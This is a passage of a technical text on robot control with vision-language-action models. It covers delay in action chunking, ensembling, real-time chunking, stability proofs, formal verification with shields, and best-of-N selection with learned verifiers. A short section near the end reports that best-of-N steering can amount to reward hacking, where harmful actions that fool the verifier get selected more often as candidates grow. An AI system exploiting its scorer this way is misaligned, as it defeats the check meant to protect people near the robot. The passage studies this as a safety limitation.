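The image is also out of date before the first command runs. *FutureRTC* (Jiang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) breaks down this inference delay for a two-armed robot whose model ran on another computer. Running the model took about 99 ms, communication 40 ms, and data processing and logging 30 ms. The total was about 170 ms, or five steps at 30 commands a second.

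If a robot waits for the network to compute the next chunk, it pauses between chunks. Asynchronous execution avoids this pause by having the robot follow the old chunk while the network computes the next one. The software then has to skip the start of the new chunk, because the time for those commands has passed. When Jiang's group ran a small VLA model on LIBERO with a delay of five steps, the model succeeded in 70.3% of episodes with the skip and 26.1% without it.

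Suppose the example arm's network needs $d$ steps to produce a chunk and starts a new one every $s$ steps. If something changes just after the camera takes an image, the next image comes $s$ steps later and the first command based on it another $d$ steps after that. At speed $v$ and with a step length of $\Delta t$, the arm meanwhile moves up to

$$D=v\,(s+d)\,\Delta t$$

With a delay of 0.2 seconds, or two steps, this gives:

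| New chunk every | Time without feedback | Distance at 0.5 m/s | Distance at 0.25 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 0.4 s | 20 cm | 10 cm |
| 4 steps | 0.6 s | 30 cm | 15 cm |
| 6 steps | 0.8 s | 40 cm | 20 cm |

A network that works on one chunk at a time can't start the next chunk until it finishes the current one, so $s$ must be at least $d$. The old chunk must also last until the new one arrives, so $s+d$ can be at most eight. Together, these limits mean the delay $d$ can be at most four steps. To keep the arm moving without pauses, the network therefore has to generate a chunk's 56 tokens within 0.4 seconds, or about 7 ms per token. If a chunk could take the full 0.8 seconds, 14 ms per token would be enough.

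### When two draws disagree

Suppose a box stands 15 cm in front of the gripper. In the old chunk, the gripper moves 10 cm forward in two steps and then turns left. In the newly sampled chunk, it moves right for two steps and then forward. Either chunk alone would avoid the box. But while the network computes the new chunk, the arm executes the old chunk's two forward steps. The software then skips the new chunk's two steps to the right, and the next forward command drives the gripper into the box.

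Even if the arm misses the box, switching from full speed left to full speed right within one step takes an acceleration of 10 m/s², about that of free fall. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) describes the same problem with one plan that passes above an obstacle and another that passes below it, and notes that the resulting jerk also takes the robot outside the motions in its training data.

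Frequent replanning makes it more likely that successive plans will pass the box on different sides. If left and right are equally likely in each of four independent draws, all four give the same side only one time in eight. Once the arm has moved clearly to one side, the new image usually makes that side the more likely choice, so the risk is greatest while the arm is still in front of the box. There it can alternate between small movements left and right without getting past the box.

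Zeng's group saw similar failures when their policies replanned often. One arm kept aligning itself with the table leg but never grasped it. Another headed for a light switch, changed course towards a knob and collided. These policies generated actions from random noise, but without the randomness the first arm would still have had no record of how long it had been aligning. A greedy controller can also switch routes when two options score nearly the same, and random sampling adds switches when the scores are further apart.

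### Averaging overlapping chunks

If the controller predicts a new chunk before the old one runs out, it has several predictions for the same moment, which temporal ensembling averages. *BAKU* (2024) describes the usual version, in which the policy predicts a chunk at every step and the prediction with index $i$, counted from the oldest, gets the weight $e^{-mi}$. With three predictions and $m=0.1$, the normalized weights are 37%, 33% and 30%, so the prediction from the oldest image counts most. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023) reports gains of 3.3% and 4% from this method for two policies.

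Averaging reduces the effect of a single bad draw. If seven of eight predictions are +25.2 mm and one is −24.8 mm, the arm moves 19 mm forward instead of jerking backwards. But if one prediction is 5 cm left and another is 5 cm right, averaging them sends the arm straight ahead into the box. In Black and colleagues' tests on twelve fast-moving simulated tasks, averaging did poorly even with no delay. On real robots with an added delay of 100 or 200 ms, it caused oscillations strong enough to trigger the protective stop.

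It can also hurt slower tasks. *Mixture of Horizons in Action Chunking* (2025) tested a variant that gives similar predictions more weight. The success rate of π0.5, an earlier model in the same series as π0.7, fell from 95.4% to 90.6% on LIBERO's ten long tasks. The paper attributes this to small offsets from the current best plan that add up over a long task.

The median protects against outliers better than the mean. In the example with eight predictions, the median stays at +25.2 mm. *Median Temporal Ensembling* (2026) compared the two in 25 combinations of settings and corrupted inputs. The median was never worse and was significantly better in 15. When some camera images were blank, the robot picked up a can in 51% of attempts with the mean and 69% with the median. The median can still fail if the predictions split evenly between two routes, or if it takes the sideways movement from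 one plan and the forward movement from another.

### Keeping the draw that fits the old plan

Another remedy is to draw several chunks and execute the one that best continues the previous plan. Liu, Ibn Hamid and colleagues (2024), in *Bidirectional Decoding*, do this at every step. For each candidate, they add up its distance from the old chunk over the steps where the two overlap:

$$\mathcal{L}_B=\sum_{k}\gamma^{k}\,\big\|a^{\text{new}}_{t+k}-a^{\text{old}}_{t+k}\big\|$$

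The factor $\gamma$ gives less weight to steps further ahead, where the old plan is less certain. Scoring by distance alone would also preserve a bad old plan, so a second score favours candidates that resemble other draws from the trained policy and differ from draws by an early, undertrained version of it. The controller chooses the candidate with the best total score.

This method needs random sampling. Even if only 40% of draws go left, 16 independent draws will almost certainly include at least one that does. The arm can then keep to the left while still using the latest image.

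With diffusion policies on seven simulated tasks, bidirectional decoding raised success by 32% relative to executing a single draw at every step. The gain was smaller with a token-based policy that pushed a T-shaped block. Executing longer chunks succeeded in 64% of episodes, replanning at every step in 49%, and replanning with bidirectional decoding in 54%. Under strong random disturbances to the robot's motion, the three rates were 13%, 30% and 32%, so most of the advantage over longer chunks came from looking more often. Drawing 16 candidates took 26 ms, compared with 13 ms for one.

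### Continuing the motion under way

Real-time chunking, the method that Black, Galliker and Levine developed for flow and diffusion policies, makes the new chunk fit the commands that will run while the network computes:

1. While the old chunk is running, the software estimates the delay $d$ from the longest of several recent delays.
2. It fixes the first $d$ commands of the new chunk to the old chunk's values, because the robot will execute those in any case.
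3. It pulls the other overlapping commands towards the old plan, with a weight that falls the further ahead they lie.
4. It leaves the last $s$ commands free, because the old chunk doesn't reach that far.

For a chunk of eight with $d=2$ and $s=4$, the weights are 1, 1, 0.37, 0.08 and four zeros. At each pass in turning noise into motion, the software estimates the finished chunk, compares it with the old one using these weights, and adjusts the next pass to reduce the difference.

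On six real two-armed tasks, including lighting a candle with a match, adding 100 or 200 ms of delay did not slow a robot using this method. A robot that paused between chunks slowed further with each increase in delay. The method's extra computation raised the network's running time from 76 to 97 ms.

*Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025) presents a later version that moves this work into training. The network is given the correct first $d$ commands, with $d$ chosen at random, and learns to produce only the rest. This cut the total delay from 135 to 108 ms, with similar results in building boxes and making espresso. In simulation, it did better than the original at delays of two or more steps. However, engineers must choose the range of delays before training, and the method can't give partial weight to the old plan beyond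 the fixed commands.

The example arm can use the same idea without retraining, because it generates its bin tokens in time order. With a delay of two steps, the software fills in the 14 tokens for the actions already due to run, and the network generates the other 42. This wouldn't work with FAST, where one token can affect the whole chunk.

Fixing commands also preserves mistakes, because the new chunk continues from a bad sample instead of replacing it. Only a component below the model, such as a filter that checks each command, can still intervene. Consistency can also reduce useful variety. *Reactive Real-Time Flow Policies via Asynchronous Distribution Alignment* (2026) finds that real-time chunking produces a narrower range of motions than the original policy when the demonstrations depend on history.

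### A smooth join doesn't update the image

Jiang's group compared these methods on LIBERO, using π0.5 and executing 25 commands per chunk. The table shows success rates for different delays.

| Method | 5 steps | 10 steps | 15 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct switch to the new chunk | 89.5% | 82.7% | 76.3% | 68.3% |
| Averaging | 87.8% | 84.3% | 80.6% | 74.8% |
| Bidirectional decoding | 90.3% | 84.0% | 76.1% | 71.3% |
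| Real-time chunking | 89.9% | 83.2% | 77.5% | 73.7% |
| Real-time chunking, training version | 89.4% | 84.0% | 77.9% | 74.0% |
| FutureRTC | 94.2% | 92.4% | 91.0% | 88.5% |

Averaging does comparatively well on LIBERO, probably because its tasks rarely offer two distinct routes that averaging could mix. The methods that only join chunks more smoothly still plan from an old image, and they all lose at least 13 percentage points as the delay grows from 5 to 20 steps.

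FutureRTC estimates what the camera will show when the new chunk starts. A small added network shifts the features of the old image according to the commands due to run, fills in newly visible areas and corrects the expected arm position. This takes only a few milliseconds and keeps success much higher. But the forecast relies on the old image and the robot's commands, so it can't show a hand that entered the scene after the camera took the image.

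### Setting the interval

Clearance sets an upper limit on the interval. If $c$ is the distance to the nearest thing the arm must not hit, and $b$ is its braking distance, then

$$s\le\frac{c-b}{v\,\Delta t}-d$$

Suppose the clearance is 15 cm, the braking distance 1 cm and the delay two steps. At 0.5 m/s, the limit is 0.8 steps, which the arm can't meet because the network needs two steps per chunk. At 0.25 m/s, the limit is 3.6, so the arm can start a new chunk every three steps. Slowing down near obstacles often helps more than replanning faster, since the interval can't be shorter than the delay. The delay in this formula should be the longest measured, including network communication, rather than the average.

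The formula assumes that the obstacle stands still and that the policy responds correctly to the next image. If a person can approach at 1.5 m/s, the five steps without feedback in this example add 75 cm to the required clearance. Adding a separate sensor that can stop the arm at any time is better than shortening the chunk.

Within the limit, the best interval depends on the task. To choose it, an engineer can repeat the nudge test while the arm finishes a chunk without feedback. If the offset shrinks, a longer interval is reasonable. If the offset grows, as it may during insertion or balancing, the arm needs frequent feedback. It also needs a policy that has learned to recover, because replanning alone rarely shrank errors in Goyal's tests.

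If the arm hovers or keeps switching between motions when the interval between looks is short, its policy may need more history. Zeng's group tested this on two real tasks, dispensing a single pill and sliding a paper slip into a small bag. Policies with two images of context did best when they executed eight commands before looking again. Policies with eight images did best with two commands and succeeded more often overall.

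The interval can also vary during a run. *React When You Need To* (2026) proposes starting a new prediction when the scene changes instead of at a fixed rate. The example arm should still have a fixed maximum interval in case the change detector misses something. That maximum is six steps on an empty table with a two-step delay, and three steps near the box at half speed.

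## What control theory can still guarantee

Control theory can supply proofs for the low-level loop that drives each joint, but not for the network that chooses the loop's targets. Such a proof covers every situation that meets its conditions, whereas a nudge test shows only how an arm recovers in the situations an engineer tried. Random sampling makes a proof for the network harder, but it isn't the main reason the network lacks one.

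### What a proof needs

A classical guarantee has four parts: a model of how the robot moves, a known control law, a limit on outside disturbances, and a proof that the robot then stays where it should. The simplest case has no disturbance at all. Take one joint of the example arm with inertia $I$ and no gravity load, while the PD controller pulls it towards a fixed target:

$$I\ddot q = K_p\,(q_{\text{target}}-q)-K_d\,\dot q$$

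Define a quantity that works like energy:

$$V=\tfrac12 I\dot q^2+\tfrac12 K_p\,(q-q_{\text{target}})^2,\qquad \frac{dV}{dt}=-K_d\,\dot q^2$$

$V$ never rises, so the joint can't swing further from its target than its initial energy allows. It also loses energy whenever it moves, so it eventually comes to rest at the target.

$V$ is a Lyapunov function, which means that it is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and never increases. Finding such a function proves Lyapunov stability. If $x$ is the deviation from the target, then for every tolerance $\epsilon>0$ there is a starting distance $\delta>0$ such that

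$$|x_0|<\delta\;\Rightarrow\;|x_t|<\epsilon\quad\text{for all } t\ge 0$$

Input-to-state stability adds disturbances $w$. It requires that

$$|x_t|\le \beta(|x_0|,t)+\gamma\Big(\max_{s<t}|w_s|\Big)$$

where $\beta$ fades to zero over time and $\gamma$ grows with the largest disturbance, starting from zero. For the one-dimensional offset $x_{t+1}=a\,x_t+w_t$, with $0\le a<1$ and disturbances of at most $W$, this becomes

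$$|x_t|\le a^t|x_0|+\frac{W}{1-a}$$

The 1.95 mm limit on accumulated rounding errors at $a=0.9$ was one instance of this formula.

### Treating a random draw as a disturbance

An engineer can apply the same formula to a sampled policy by writing each command as

$$u_t=k(x_t)+d_t$$

where $k$ is a control law with a known proof and $d_t$ is the difference between its command and the one the network drew. The proof then needs no probabilities, only a limit on $d_t$.

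A finite vocabulary always limits $d_t$. The example arm's commands run from −50 to +50 mm, so $d_t$ can't exceed 100 mm. With $a=0.9$, the offset is guaranteed only to stay within $100/0.1=1{,}000$ mm. That is further than many tabletop arms can reach, so the bound is correct but useless.

If the software keeps only tokens within 5 mm of $k(x_t)$ and gets a new image after every command, the limit drops to 50 mm. If the arm executes eight commands per image, the errors can add 40 mm before any correction, and the limit rises to 70 mm.

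Top-k and top-p don't provide this protection, because they can keep a distant token if it is probable enough. Filtering tokens by distance requires running the known controller $k$ alongside the network. With FAST or a learned codebook, the software would have to apply the distance cutoff to the decoded commands.

The definition of stability that Cao and Xie use allows for a robot that is stable only while every command error stays below some radius. A single token can produce a larger error, and the proof then no longer applies, even if all later commands are good.

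### The chance of ever leaving a region

Worst-case limits ignore how rare large errors are. A probabilistic proof uses that information by finding a quantity $W_t\ge0$ whose expected next value, given everything so far, is never above its current value. Such a quantity is a supermartingale, and Ville's inequality limits how likely it is ever to rise above a threshold $\lambda$:

$$P\Big(\sup_t W_t>\lambda\Big)\le\frac{W_0}{\lambda}$$

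If the size of the gripper's offset is a supermartingale that starts at 2 mm, the chance that it ever exceeds 50 mm is at most 4%, however long the arm runs.

With persistent noise, the gripper's expected distance from its path can't always shrink or stay the same. When the gripper is exactly on the path, the distance is zero, so any random error makes its expected value positive. Steinhardt and Tedrake point out in *Finite-time Regional Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* that choosing a different quantity doesn't help. For smooth dynamics, no supermartingale that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere exists unless the noise vanishes at the target. There is no reason to expect a sampling policy to meet this condition, because its actions can remain random even when the gripper is on its path.

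Their remedy, which builds on work by Harold Kushner in the 1960s, is to let the expected value grow by up to $c$ per step. If $W$ is at least $\lambda$ everywhere outside the region, then

$$P(\text{leaving within } T \text{ steps})\le\frac{W_0+cT}{\lambda}$$

This guarantee weakens with every step, at a rate that depends on the choice of $W$. Suppose the gripper starts on its path and must stay within 15 mm of it, $a=0.9$, and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 mm. With $W=x^2$, the expected value of $W$ grows by at most 1 per step, so the bound after $T$ steps is $T/225$, which reaches 100% after 225 steps, or 22.5 seconds. With $W=e^{0.075x^2}-1$, the expected value grows by at most 0.1 per step and $\lambda$ is about 21 million, so the bound is 1 in 6,000 for a whole hour and reaches 100% after about eight months.

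Steinhardt and Tedrake used exponential functions like the second one on a simulated pendulum balancing upright under random disturbances. For a fairly wide range of starting states, they proved that the chance of tilting more than 30° within an hour, or 360,000 steps, was below 1 in 1,000. A linear approximation put the risk as low as 1 in 10 billion, so the proven bound was very loose, but still useful.

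A better proof can't always remove the time limit. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues, 2023) explains that a system with unbounded noise will eventually leave any bounded region, because sooner or later a large enough disturbance will occur.

Although token errors are bounded, softmax sampling without a cut-off gives every token some probability, so a run of outward commands long enough to push the arm out of the region is always possible. A run of ten such tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000, is too unlikely to expect in practice, but a single token is enough to hit someone's hand if the gripper is 5 cm away from it. A cut-off based on distance can rule out such runs altogether.

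### A bound worked through

*Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) derives a sharper bound from Freedman's inequality. The bound requires only the largest possible error and a limit on the variance, so it still holds if the distribution changes within those limits.

Suppose the example arm moves forward past a box that stands 50 mm to the left of the gripper. Each command adds a random sideways error that averages zero, never exceeds $\delta=5$ mm and has a standard deviation of at most $\sigma=1$ mm. The arm doesn't correct these errors, so $a=1$. If $h_0=50$ mm is the initial clearance, the chance of hitting the box within $T$ commands is at most

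$$\left(\frac{v}{\ell+v}\right)^{\ell+v}e^{\ell},\qquad \ell=\frac{h_0}{\delta}=10,\quad v=\frac{\sigma^2T}{\delta^2}=\frac{T}{25}$$

For 30 seconds, $T=300$ and $v=12$, which gives $(12/22)^{22}e^{10}\approx0.036$.

| Duration | Proven upper bound | Estimate from a normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| 1 minute | 16% | 4% |
| 2 minutes | 38% | 15% |
| 10 minutes | 81% | 52% |

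Ten errors of 5 mm to the left would bring the gripper to the box in one second, so a worst-case proof can't guarantee anything after the first second. The probabilistic bound is still useful after 30 seconds, though it is about nine times the estimated risk. Cosner's group saw the same pattern in a one-dimensional simulation with three kinds of noise, where the bound was well above the simulated failure rate but much less pessimistic than the worst case.

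The bound is sensitive to its assumptions. Without a distance cutoff, a single error could be as large as 100 mm, and the 30-second bound would rise from 3.6% to 36% even if the standard deviation stayed at 1 mm.

A small bias has a larger effect. If the errors average 0.1 mm towards the box per command, about a quarter of the width of one bin, the bound rises to 55%. Greedy decoding removes the random variation but may have a bias of this size or larger. The condition also has to hold in every state the arm might reach, so a small average error on recorded images doesn't establish it.

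### Steering with coarse commands

Control engineers studied rounding to bins before robot controllers used tokens, because digital sensors and communication links transmit only a limited number of values. Delchamps (1990), in *Stabilizing a linear system with quantized state feedback*, considered unstable linear systems whose controller receives rounded measurements. No control strategy makes every run of such a system converge to zero, but if the system isn't too unstable, a suitable strategy can keep it very close to zero for a long time. Ordinary linear feedback applied to the rounded values leads to chaotic motion.

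Rounding commands to the nearest bin has a similar effect. Suppose an offset $x$ grows by 10% per step if uncorrected, and a controller measures it exactly. The ideal correction is $-1.1x$, but the rounded command can miss it by up to 0.195 mm, so the gripper stays within that distance of its path without settling on it. However, once the offset exceeds 50 cm, it grows by more than 5 cm per step, which is more than the largest command can remove.

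The example arm can't hold exactly still. With 256 equal bins from −50 to +50 mm, the two bins nearest zero decode to −0.195 and +0.195 mm. If greedy decoding repeatedly selects the same bin, the gripper drifts 2 mm a second until the policy reacts.

Brockett and Liberzon (2000) showed in *Quantized Feedback Stabilization of Linear Systems* that a controller can avoid this limit by changing the size of the steps between measured values while it runs. It first "zooms out" until the measuring range covers the system's state. Then it applies feedback and "zooms in", using smaller steps as the state approaches the target. The error goes to zero even though the number of possible measured values stays the same. In many cases, three values per coordinate are enough, as with a sensor that reports only "too low", "normal" or "too high".

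If the controller has only a finite set of step sizes, the result weakens to practical stability, which means the system converges only to a neighbourhood of the target. Disturbances also prevent exact convergence. To handle them, Liberzon and Nešić (2007), in *Input-to-state stabilization of linear systems with quantized state measurements*, repeatedly zoom out and in again to restore input-to-state stability.

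A VLA model's bins stay fixed after training, so at best it can bring the system to a neighbourhood of the target. Tokenizers such as ReAT go from coarse to fine within a chunk, but all their tokens come from the same image, whereas zooming needs a new measurement at each stage.

The data-rate theorem states how much information feedback needs. Braslavsky, Middleton and Freudenberg, in *Feedback Stabilization over SNR Constrained Channels*, give the condition, which they credit to Nair and Evans. A controller can stabilize a linear system over a digital link if and only if the link carries more than

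$$R>\sum_{|\eta_i|\ge1}\log_2|\eta_i|\quad\text{bits per step}$$

where the $\eta_i$ are the system's unstable eigenvalues, the factors by which deviations grow per step. An offset that grows by 10% per step needs only 0.14 bits per command. Even if the arm looks only once every eight commands, it needs just 1.1 bits per look. One token from a vocabulary of 256 can carry eight bits.

The example arm therefore has far more bins than stability requires, and coarse commands reduce its precision without making it unstable. But the theorem shows only what a well-designed controller could achieve with those bits. It doesn't guarantee that a network will choose tokens that correct the offset, and a random draw can replace a useful token with a useless one.

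### Why greedy decoding doesn't supply the proof

All these results rely on a known control law. If an operator switches to greedy decoding, the random part of $d_t$ disappears, but the control law is then to choose the token the network scores highest for the current image. Nobody has a formula for that law simple enough to use in a proof.

Formal verification tries to close this gap by checking a network against a rule for every input in a given set. In effect, the verifier searches for an input $x$ that meets a condition $P$ and leads the network $N$ to an output with a forbidden property $Q$:

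$$\exists x:\;P(x)\wedge Q(N(x))$$

Formal verification checks whether any input in a given set makes a neural network break a rule. If none does, the network obeys the rule everywhere in that set. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) notes that this problem is NP-complete in general, so the work can grow exponentially with the network's size. Existing tools handle only networks far smaller than a vision-language-action (VLA) model.

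Even a faster verifier would leave two problems unsolved. First, someone would have to define mathematically which camera images can occur and which of them show, for example, a hand near the gripper. Second, a proof about motion would need a model of what happens when the arm touches, pushes or drops something. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot manipulation, separates formal guarantees from statistical and empirical evidence and finds little formal support for long tasks that involve contact.

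Randomness alone doesn't rule out verification. In *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues verify the stability of systems with random disturbances, using a neural network to represent the supermartingale. So if engineers could verify the greedy version of a controller, they could probably extend the proof to truncated sampling by treating the sampling as a small disturbance. Switching off sampling in an unverified controller doesn't give them a proof to extend.

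### Verifying one small part

Corsi and colleagues avoid the size problem by splitting the controller. Their design, FEARL (Foundation-Enabled Assured Robot Learning), uses a large network to process the images and instructions. This network passes a short list of numbers between −1 and 1 to a safety module, a second network with just two layers of 32 units. The safety module chooses the robot's action using these numbers and simple sensor readings, such as distances from a laser scanner.

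The verifier checks only the safety module. One rule for an indoor robot forbids driving forward when something ahead is within 20 cm. The module's output has to satisfy this rule for every possible list from the large network, so the proof holds even if that network's output is completely wrong about the scene.

The module breaks the rules for some inputs, so before the robot runs, the verifier marks the regions of the input space where the module obeys them. In the other regions, a shield checks each proposed action and replaces any that breaks a rule.

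This was tested in three simulated settings, with two different large networks used for the indoor one. In the table, a violation means a collision or leaving the permitted area.

| Simulated test | Input space certified | Success without shield | Success with shield | Violations without shield | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a disc in a square | 99.4% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.09% |
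| Indoor robot, custom network | 78.9% | 73.1% | 71.3% | 1.3% | 0.12% |
| Indoor robot, small VLA model | 91.2% | 80.1% | 68.2% | 2.7% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor four-legged robot | 82.7% | 89.6% | 87.2% | 1.6% | 0.74% |

With the shield, there were no violations in any of the tests. But the VLA version's success rate fell by 12 percentage points, even though the shield replaced only about one action in 90. On a real wheeled robot, the success rate was 61.1% with or without the shield, while the collision rate fell from 27.8% to zero with it. Each figure comes from only 18 episodes, so the result is encouraging but doesn't establish that the true collision rate is low.

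The certificate is probabilistic. In the simulated tests, the verifier's target was 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified region, by volume, breaks a rule. If the robot spends much of its time in the faulty part, it will break the rule more than 0.5% of the time, and the shield doesn't check actions there.

The rules also depend on what the sensors detect. The indoor robot uses 11 laser readings spread over 180°, which leaves gaps of about 6 cm between neighbouring rays at a distance of 20 cm, so a thin table leg could go undetected. On the real robot, the software replaces a missing reading with the maximum distance of 3 m, so a surface that returns no signal is treated as free space. In both cases, the robot can hit something even when the module follows its rule.

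For robots with a few discrete actions, the researchers describe how to prove that the module's most probable action is never a forbidden one. This proof covers only greedy decoding, where the controller always takes the most probable action. A controller that samples from the module's probabilities could still draw a forbidden action unless the software removes those actions first.

FEARL has not yet been shown to work on an arm like the one in the example. Its tests involved navigation with three or four possible actions, whereas the arm chooses among 256 values in each of seven dimensions. The method also excludes rules that depend on understanding the scene, such as not placing a glass near the edge of a table. In the cup-and-tray task, a small module might learn to keep the gripper away from a box at a known position, but it couldn't tell from joint angles and distances whether the cup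 is full.

### Limits below the model

The guarantees that survive untouched are those that don't depend on which command the model chooses. A speed limit in the low-level controller needs only one line:

$$v_{\text{out}}=\min\{\max\{v,-v_{\max}\},\,v_{\max}\}$$

A speed limit enforced by the arm's controller holds for any command, whether it comes from greedy decoding, random sampling or a corrupted file. If the limit is 0.25 m/s along each axis and the arm receives ten commands per second, the gripper can move at most 2.5 cm along an axis per command. Halving the top speed cuts the arm's maximum kinetic energy to a quarter.

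Torque limits also cap the steady force an arm can apply. If a joint can apply at most 30 N·m and the gripper is 0.6 m from its axis, the joint can push steadily at the gripper with at most $30/0.6=50$ N. In a collision, the arm's momentum can briefly raise the force above this, so the arm also needs a speed limit.

These limits hold only if the model and its software can't change them. The detokenizer's ±5 cm range isn't such a limit, because loading the wrong scaling file could change it to ±50 cm. A separate controller should enforce the limits, and an engineer should test them by sending commands that exceed them. Kim and colleagues name ISO 10218 as one of the industrial standards for the physical safety of robots.

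The proof that the joint controller will settle each joint at a fixed target still holds, as long as the torque stays below its limit. But the model sets a new target every tenth of a second, and the proof doesn't cover whether that target is a good one, so an arm can obey every speed and torque limit and still tip a full cup over someone's hand.

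## Selecting or barring actions during decoding

Speed and torque limits apply to finished commands, but software can also intervene while the network is still producing a command. It can draw several candidates and execute the best one, or it can remove tokens that would break a written rule. Choosing among candidates requires random sampling, while removing tokens also works with greedy decoding.

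### Drawing several candidates and keeping one

Kwok's group at Stanford built the best-known system of the first kind on top of OpenVLA, which predicts one command at a time. As Kwok, Agia and colleagues (2025), in *RoboMonkey*, describe it, the real robot chose each command in four steps:

1. The software draws five commands at temperature 1.
2. It fits a normal distribution to their displacements and rotations, and takes a majority vote on whether the gripper should be open or closed.
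3. It draws 16 candidates from the fitted distribution, which costs almost no time.
4. A second network with 7 billion parameters, the verifier, scores each candidate, and the robot executes the one with the highest score.

The researchers trained the verifier on 20 million pairs of commands. In each pair, the better command was the one closer to what a human operator had done in the same situation. The verifier therefore learned to recognize human-like commands but not to assess harm directly, since a 10 mm error towards someone's hand counts the same as a 10 mm error away from it.

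Fitting a normal distribution saves time, but it can turn one bad draw into several bad candidates. In the three-bin example, the backward jerk has a probability of 1.3% at temperature 1, so about 6% of sets of five draws contain at least one. If one draw is the jerk (−24.8 mm) and the other four are +25.2 mm, the fitted distribution has a mean of 15.2 mm and a standard deviation of 20 mm. About 22% of the candidates sampled from it, or three or four out of 16, would move the gripper backwards, and the verifier would have to reject all of them.

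### How much more candidates help

To find out what selection could achieve at best, Kwok and colleagues took 1,000 recorded situations, generated up to 10,000 candidates for each, and assumed a perfect verifier that always picks the candidate closest to the operator's command. The remaining error $E$ fell roughly as a power of the number of candidates $k$:

$$\log E\approx \log a+b\log k$$

For OpenVLA, 10,000 candidates reduced the error by 59.3%. If the same power law holds from the first candidate onwards, the exponent $b$ is about −0.10, and each tenfold increase in candidates cuts the error by only 20%.

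This curve measures whether the set contains a good command. Even commands drawn uniformly at random beat OpenVLA's greedy choice once there were more than 100 of them, but only because the perfect verifier had access to the correct answer. Choosing among 64 candidates with the trained verifier reduced the error by 21% compared with greedy decoding.

That was enough to raise a real arm's success rate from 35% to 60% on four tasks with unfamiliar objects or instructions, with 40 trials per method. On LIBERO's ten long tasks, for which the researchers retrained both networks, the success rate rose from 49.8% to 56.5%. Two of those tasks didn't improve, including placing two moka pots on a stove, which stayed at 26%.

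Selecting among 16 candidates took about 650 ms on a data-centre graphics card, including roughly 350 ms for the verifier. That allows 1.5 commands a second, but the example arm needs ten. Predicting actions in chunks wouldn't solve the problem by itself, because the arm pauses if the delay exceeds 400 ms, and drawing 56 tokens takes longer than drawing seven.

Verifiers have since become much faster, although the controller still has to sample the candidate actions. *DiVeR* (2026) trains a verifier mainly on the moments when the choice of action matters most. This verifier had a 4.6% higher success rate than one based on a vision-language model and took less than 1/700 of the time.

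### Scoring candidates without a second network

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Verifier-Free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models*, use the policy's own probabilities as the score. Their method, MG-Select, draws four candidates from π0-FAST. At each token position $i$ it compares the network's normal distribution $P_i$ with the distribution $Q_i$ that the same network gives when part of its input, such as the instruction, is blank:

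$$C=\sum_{i=1}^{5}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q_i\,\|\,P_i)$$

The robot executes the candidate with the highest $C$. A high $C$ means that the missing input greatly changes what the network would do next, which the researchers take as a sign of confidence.

They tested this on eight pick-and-place tasks in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen. With 30 demonstrations per task, greedy decoding succeeded in 5.3% of episodes, selection alone in 7.2%, and selection after extra training in 14.2%. The extra training hides the instruction or the arm's joint readings at random, so that the network has practised with blank inputs. A test with 100 demonstrations separates the two effects:

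| Training | Greedy decoding | Best of four candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 17.0% | 22.6% |
| With hidden inputs | 28.5% | 31.0% |

Most of the improvement came from the training, which also helps a greedy controller. Picking the most probable of the four candidates gave a 30.5% success rate, so the more elaborate score added little on these tasks. Using more candidates didn't help much either, with success at 30.0% for eight, 31.0% for 32 and 33.3% for 64. Choosing among four candidates takes about as long as generating one, because they share the processing of the image.

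The score is limited as a safety check because a harmful token in the fifth position or later does not change it. $P_i$ and $Q_i$ depend only on the tokens before position $i$, so the first term is the same for every candidate, and the sum over five positions depends only on the first four tokens. Summing over more positions did worse in the researchers' tests, probably because FAST encodes the broad shape of the motion in its early tokens.

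### When the selector is wrong

Once a controller picks from many candidates, its safety depends on the selector's worst mistakes. Suppose 1% of draws are harmful. The verifier recognizes 99 out of 100 of these, but gives the remaining one a higher score than any good command. The draws are independent. The controller then executes a harmful command whenever the candidates include one that fools the verifier:

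| Candidates | Harmful commands executed |
|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 1% |
| 4 | 0.04% |
| 16 | 0.16% |
| 64 | 0.64% |
| 256 | 2.5% |

Sampling a few candidate actions and having a verifier choose among them makes the controller 25 times safer than drawing a single action. Each additional candidate also increases the chance that the verifier will rate a bad action too highly and select it. With more than about 100 candidates, the controller does worse than it would with no selection.

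Discarding every candidate the verifier rates unsafe wouldn't change the lower rows, because the harmful commands are the ones it rates safe. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports this pattern in robot policies. As the number of candidates grows, the unsafe actions that get through are increasingly ones the verifier rates safe. Choosing at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be picked, reduced the problem in some conditions compared with always taking the top one, but not for every kind of verifier error.

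Kwok's group saw a related effect in V-GPS, an older selector, whose choices moved further from the operator's commands once it had more than eight candidates. The group's own verifier kept improving up to 64 candidates. But they measured its performance by distance from the operator's command, which they had also used to label its training data, so the test doesn't show how often the verifier would approve a dangerous action.

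If an operator uses selection on the example arm, 4 to 16 candidates is a sensible range, with a top-p or min-p cut-off on each draw. The cut-off keeps the most unusual commands from reaching the verifier, whose training data is least likely to include them.

### Writing a rule

A shield, like the one in FEARL, needs a formal rule but no learned score. Constrained decoding moves the shield's check into the choice of each token, so the network cannot output a forbidden one.

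Engineers often write such rules in signal temporal logic, which combines inequalities about measured quantities with words about time. A plain rule for the example arm is "for the next 0.8 seconds, always keep the gripper more than 20 mm from the box". If $d$ is the distance in millimetres, this becomes

$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,\,0.8]}\,(d-20>0)$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ stands for "globally", or always. Other operators express "eventually" and "until", as in "keep the gripper closed until the cup is over the tray".

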